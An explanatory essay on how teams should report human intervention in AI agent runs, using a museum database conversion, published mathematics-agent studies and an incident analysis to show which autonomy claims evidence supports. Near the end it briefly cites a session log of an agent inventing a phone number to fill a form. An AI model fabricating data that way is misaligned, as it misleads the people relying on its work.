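> From 3 to 12 March, an agent converted a museum's catalogue of 48,000 records to a new database. The team did not log human interventions because it had not planned to report on autonomy, so the total number is unknown. Three staff members could type messages to the agent, edit its files, change its instructions or restart its machine, and they discussed the work with each other. Before the run, they wrote the brief and fixed faults they had found in two earlier attempts, which the team had abandoned after two and four days. During the run, they typed 31 messages to the agent after the brief, and one of them remembers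 restarting the machine. When it ended, 47,100 records (98%) were correct, and they corrected the other 900 by hand. Two coders applied the rules in the appendix to the session log, which contains 5,900 tool calls. They found 64 blocked attempts and nine dead ends, which came from 23 underlying failures. They also found six replanning events, two of which followed a typed instruction. The agent got past 19 of the failures, five after a recorded human act and 14 with no human act on record. The other four remained unresolved. The team has released the session logs of all three attempts, without passwords or personal data.

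The table shows which claims the team could make on this evidence.

| Claim | Permitted? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent changed its plan six times." | Yes | The log contains the old and new plan each time |
| "The agent's 64 blocked attempts and nine dead ends came from 23 failures." | Yes | The coding rules and the log are public |
| "The third attempt converted 98% of the records correctly." | Yes | This is true however much help the agent had |
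| "People intervened at least 31 times." | With a condition | The counting rule must treat each typed message as an intervention |
| "The agent recovered from the failure on 9 March by itself." | With a condition | Other evidence must show that nobody could have helped at the time |
| "The agent met fewer obstacles than in the second attempt." | With a condition | The coders must have applied the same rules to both logs, and the attempts must cover comparable work |
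| "People intervened 31 times." | No | 31 is a minimum |
| "The agent overcame 19 obstacles alone." | No | Five followed a recorded human act, and people may have helped with the rest |
| "The agent worked autonomously." | No | People sent 31 messages and may have helped in other ways |
| "The agent was more autonomous than system X." | No | The amount of help is unknown |

The last claim would be unjustified even if system X had a complete intervention log, because a minimum can show that one agent had more interventions than another but not that it had fewer. Suppose people intervened 50 times during system X's run of the same conversion, counted by the same rule. The museum's total is at least 31, so it could be below or above 50. If people had intervened 20 times instead, the museum team could correctly report that its agent received more interventions.

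### "No interventions recorded" and "no interventions"

If the record of a run shows no interventions, a team can report "no interventions recorded." To report that the run had no interventions, the team also needs evidence that an intervention would have been recorded.

Suppose people intervened N times, and each intervention independently had a chance r of leaving a record. Then:

chance of an empty record = (1 − r)ᴺ

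With a careful log, the chance r that an intervention is recorded might be 0.9. If people intervened twice, the chance of an empty record would then be only 1%, so an empty record would be good evidence that they did not. If a careless log had an r of 0.5, the chance would be 25%. If nobody kept a log and the help took place outside the session, r is zero and the record will be empty however many times people intervened.

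The value of r also depends on the channel. With a complete session log, a team can report that nobody typed anything after the brief, but not that nobody helped in other ways. A results table should list an unlogged count as "not logged", because readers will take a zero as a measurement and may do the same with a dash.

### How real reports describe human help

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives a good account of human involvement by stage. The researchers used a GPT-5.6 Sol agent to study how many attention heads a very simple model needs to compute a given function. Attention heads are the parallel components that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text.

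| Stage | What people did |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Specified the question and the model in detail; adapted the prompt after agents in preliminary runs stopped too early |
| Main run, about 9.5 hours | Nothing after sending the prompt |
| Translation into Lean, the proof-checking software | Asked for it, chose the theorems, checked their meaning and reorganised the code |
| Search for a counterexample | Decided to search, set a one-line goal and asked for smaller examples |

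The paper's abstract mentions only that people "asked the high-level questions and reviewed the generated theorems". The stage-by-stage account is much more informative. In the counterexample search, for example, the agent found a 128-bit example without further input, but it found the published ten-bit example only after people asked for smaller ones. A claim of independence that fits the main run would therefore be wrong for the ten-bit example.

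The researchers also state that the record of the main run contains no request for approval before the agent delivered its answer. Their statement that the agent received no human input in that time is about the run itself, not just the record, so it depends partly on their word. Their word is good evidence because they ran the agent, and they have also released the record. They were equally careful in counting events, classifying 373 of the agent's 387 shell commands by purpose and reporting the other 14 as unclassified instead of guessing.

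OpenAI's account of its work on First Proof is less complete. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "limited human supervision" of an unreleased model. People sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed material between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, they also chose the best of a few attempts.

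This shows readers what kinds of help to expect, but not how often people gave it or which solutions depended on it. OpenAI added an appendix with examples that "aim to simulate" the manual interactions. These can illustrate a way of working, but they don't record what people typed. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation requires.

Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, attempted the same problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the team copied the problem statements into the prompt unchanged and passed the answers through a filter fixed in advance. They ran Aletheia twice, with different base models. By the majority opinion of the experts consulted, it solved four problems in one run and five in the other. Taking the better answer to each problem gives the headline result of six. The team published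 both sets of results, so readers can see how much of that result came from having two attempts.

The same paper describes OpenAI's solutions as having "undisclosed human guidance". "Undisclosed" is too strong, since OpenAI had described the kinds of guidance in February, but it is fair to criticize the missing details.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues also report their denominators. In a separate project, they gave Aletheia 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 possible solutions, and experts could definitively mark 200 of them as right or wrong. Of those 200, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as Erdős had meant it. That is 6.5% of the marked solutions and less than 2% of the 700 problems. Nine of the 13 were already in the literature in some form. A report that mentioned only the four new results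 would be true, but it would lead readers to greatly overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

Aletheia also produced the mathematics for a research paper with what the team calls no human intervention. The claim covers only the mathematics, because people wrote the final version. To make such distinctions clearer, the team proposes "human-AI interaction cards" and a scale that rates the AI's contribution separately from the importance of the result. The scale classifies work as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. A standard format would make reports easier to compare, but a team that kept no records would still have little reliable information to put in it.

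First Proof's rules prohibit mathematical help from people, according to Scientific American. It quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asking how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people are involved. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* adds that the second round's requirements would verify claims such as Google's "absolutely no human intervention". In a later round, the researchers ran every query themselves, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports. Having the researchers run the queries is better than asking companies for fuller disclosure, because company staff cannot help during the test.

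Reports that combine many runs or incidents need similar care. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases in which an agent's interaction with people went wrong. It codes 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy. The paper doesn't conclude that agents with less autonomy fail more often, because the databases contain only failures that somebody made public. They also don't show how many agents of each kind were in use, so failure rates can't be calculated from them.

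The study used only two levels because incident reports rarely give details such as which actions needed approval. Two coders using these broad levels agreed almost perfectly on 139 incidents (kappa = 0.95). With a five-level scale, the coders would often have had to guess, even though the results would have looked more precise. To measure how much their search had missed, the researchers checked 280 of the database entries it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study.

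### The smallest log worth keeping

A useful intervention log needs only five fields: time, person, trigger, category and effect. For the shop's website, it could look like this:

| Time | Person | Trigger | Category | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Developer | Agent asked to install a package | Approval | Installation went ahead |
| 10:20 | Developer | Noticed the wrong time zone | Correction in her own editor | Settings file changed |
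| 10:31 | Developer, on a colleague's advice | Colleague thought the holidays were out of date | Steering | Agent checked the holidays |

The second and third entries record information that the session log would miss. The effect should be whatever changed immediately. It is often unclear at the time whether the change mattered to the result, so people should judge that later.

If each entry takes a minute, logging the Dublin project's nine interventions would have taken nine minutes over ten weeks, and logging the alloy project's 16 would have taken 16 minutes. Kapoor and colleagues would have needed five minutes to log the five interventions in their App Store experiment, which took about eight hours to set up and cost about $1,000 to run. A project with hundreds of approvals would take longer, but the harness can usually record approvals and typed messages automatically, so people need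 to write down only what happens outside the session.

The harder part is remembering to do it. Each person with access should make an entry at the end of every day, even if it is only "none". An entry of "none" means the person thought about it and recalled no interventions, so a day with no entry means they forgot the log.

### Are descriptive reports too weak to publish?

A report can be worth reading even if it can't show how independently the agent worked, because many results don't depend on this. The museum's records are correct or incorrect whoever helped to convert them, and a proof that passes Lean's checks is valid even if a person suggested the key step.

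A report can also show that something happened without estimating how often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure and found all of them at both levels of autonomy. They needed only one incident of each kind at each level to show this, so they didn't have to estimate failure rates. Similarly, one session log is enough to show that an agent can invent a phone number when a form asks for one.

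A descriptive report is not enough when independence is the main result. However carefully it is worded, it cannot support a claim that an agent did two weeks of research alone. The team should drop the claim or repeat the work with an intervention log. Viswanathan and colleagues did something similar. They already had results from an earlier run, but the main run they describe is a later one, in which the agent had no access to the earlier work. That run took less than ten hours on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Repeating two weeks of work would take far more time and money, and the team would still not know how much help the agent had the first time.
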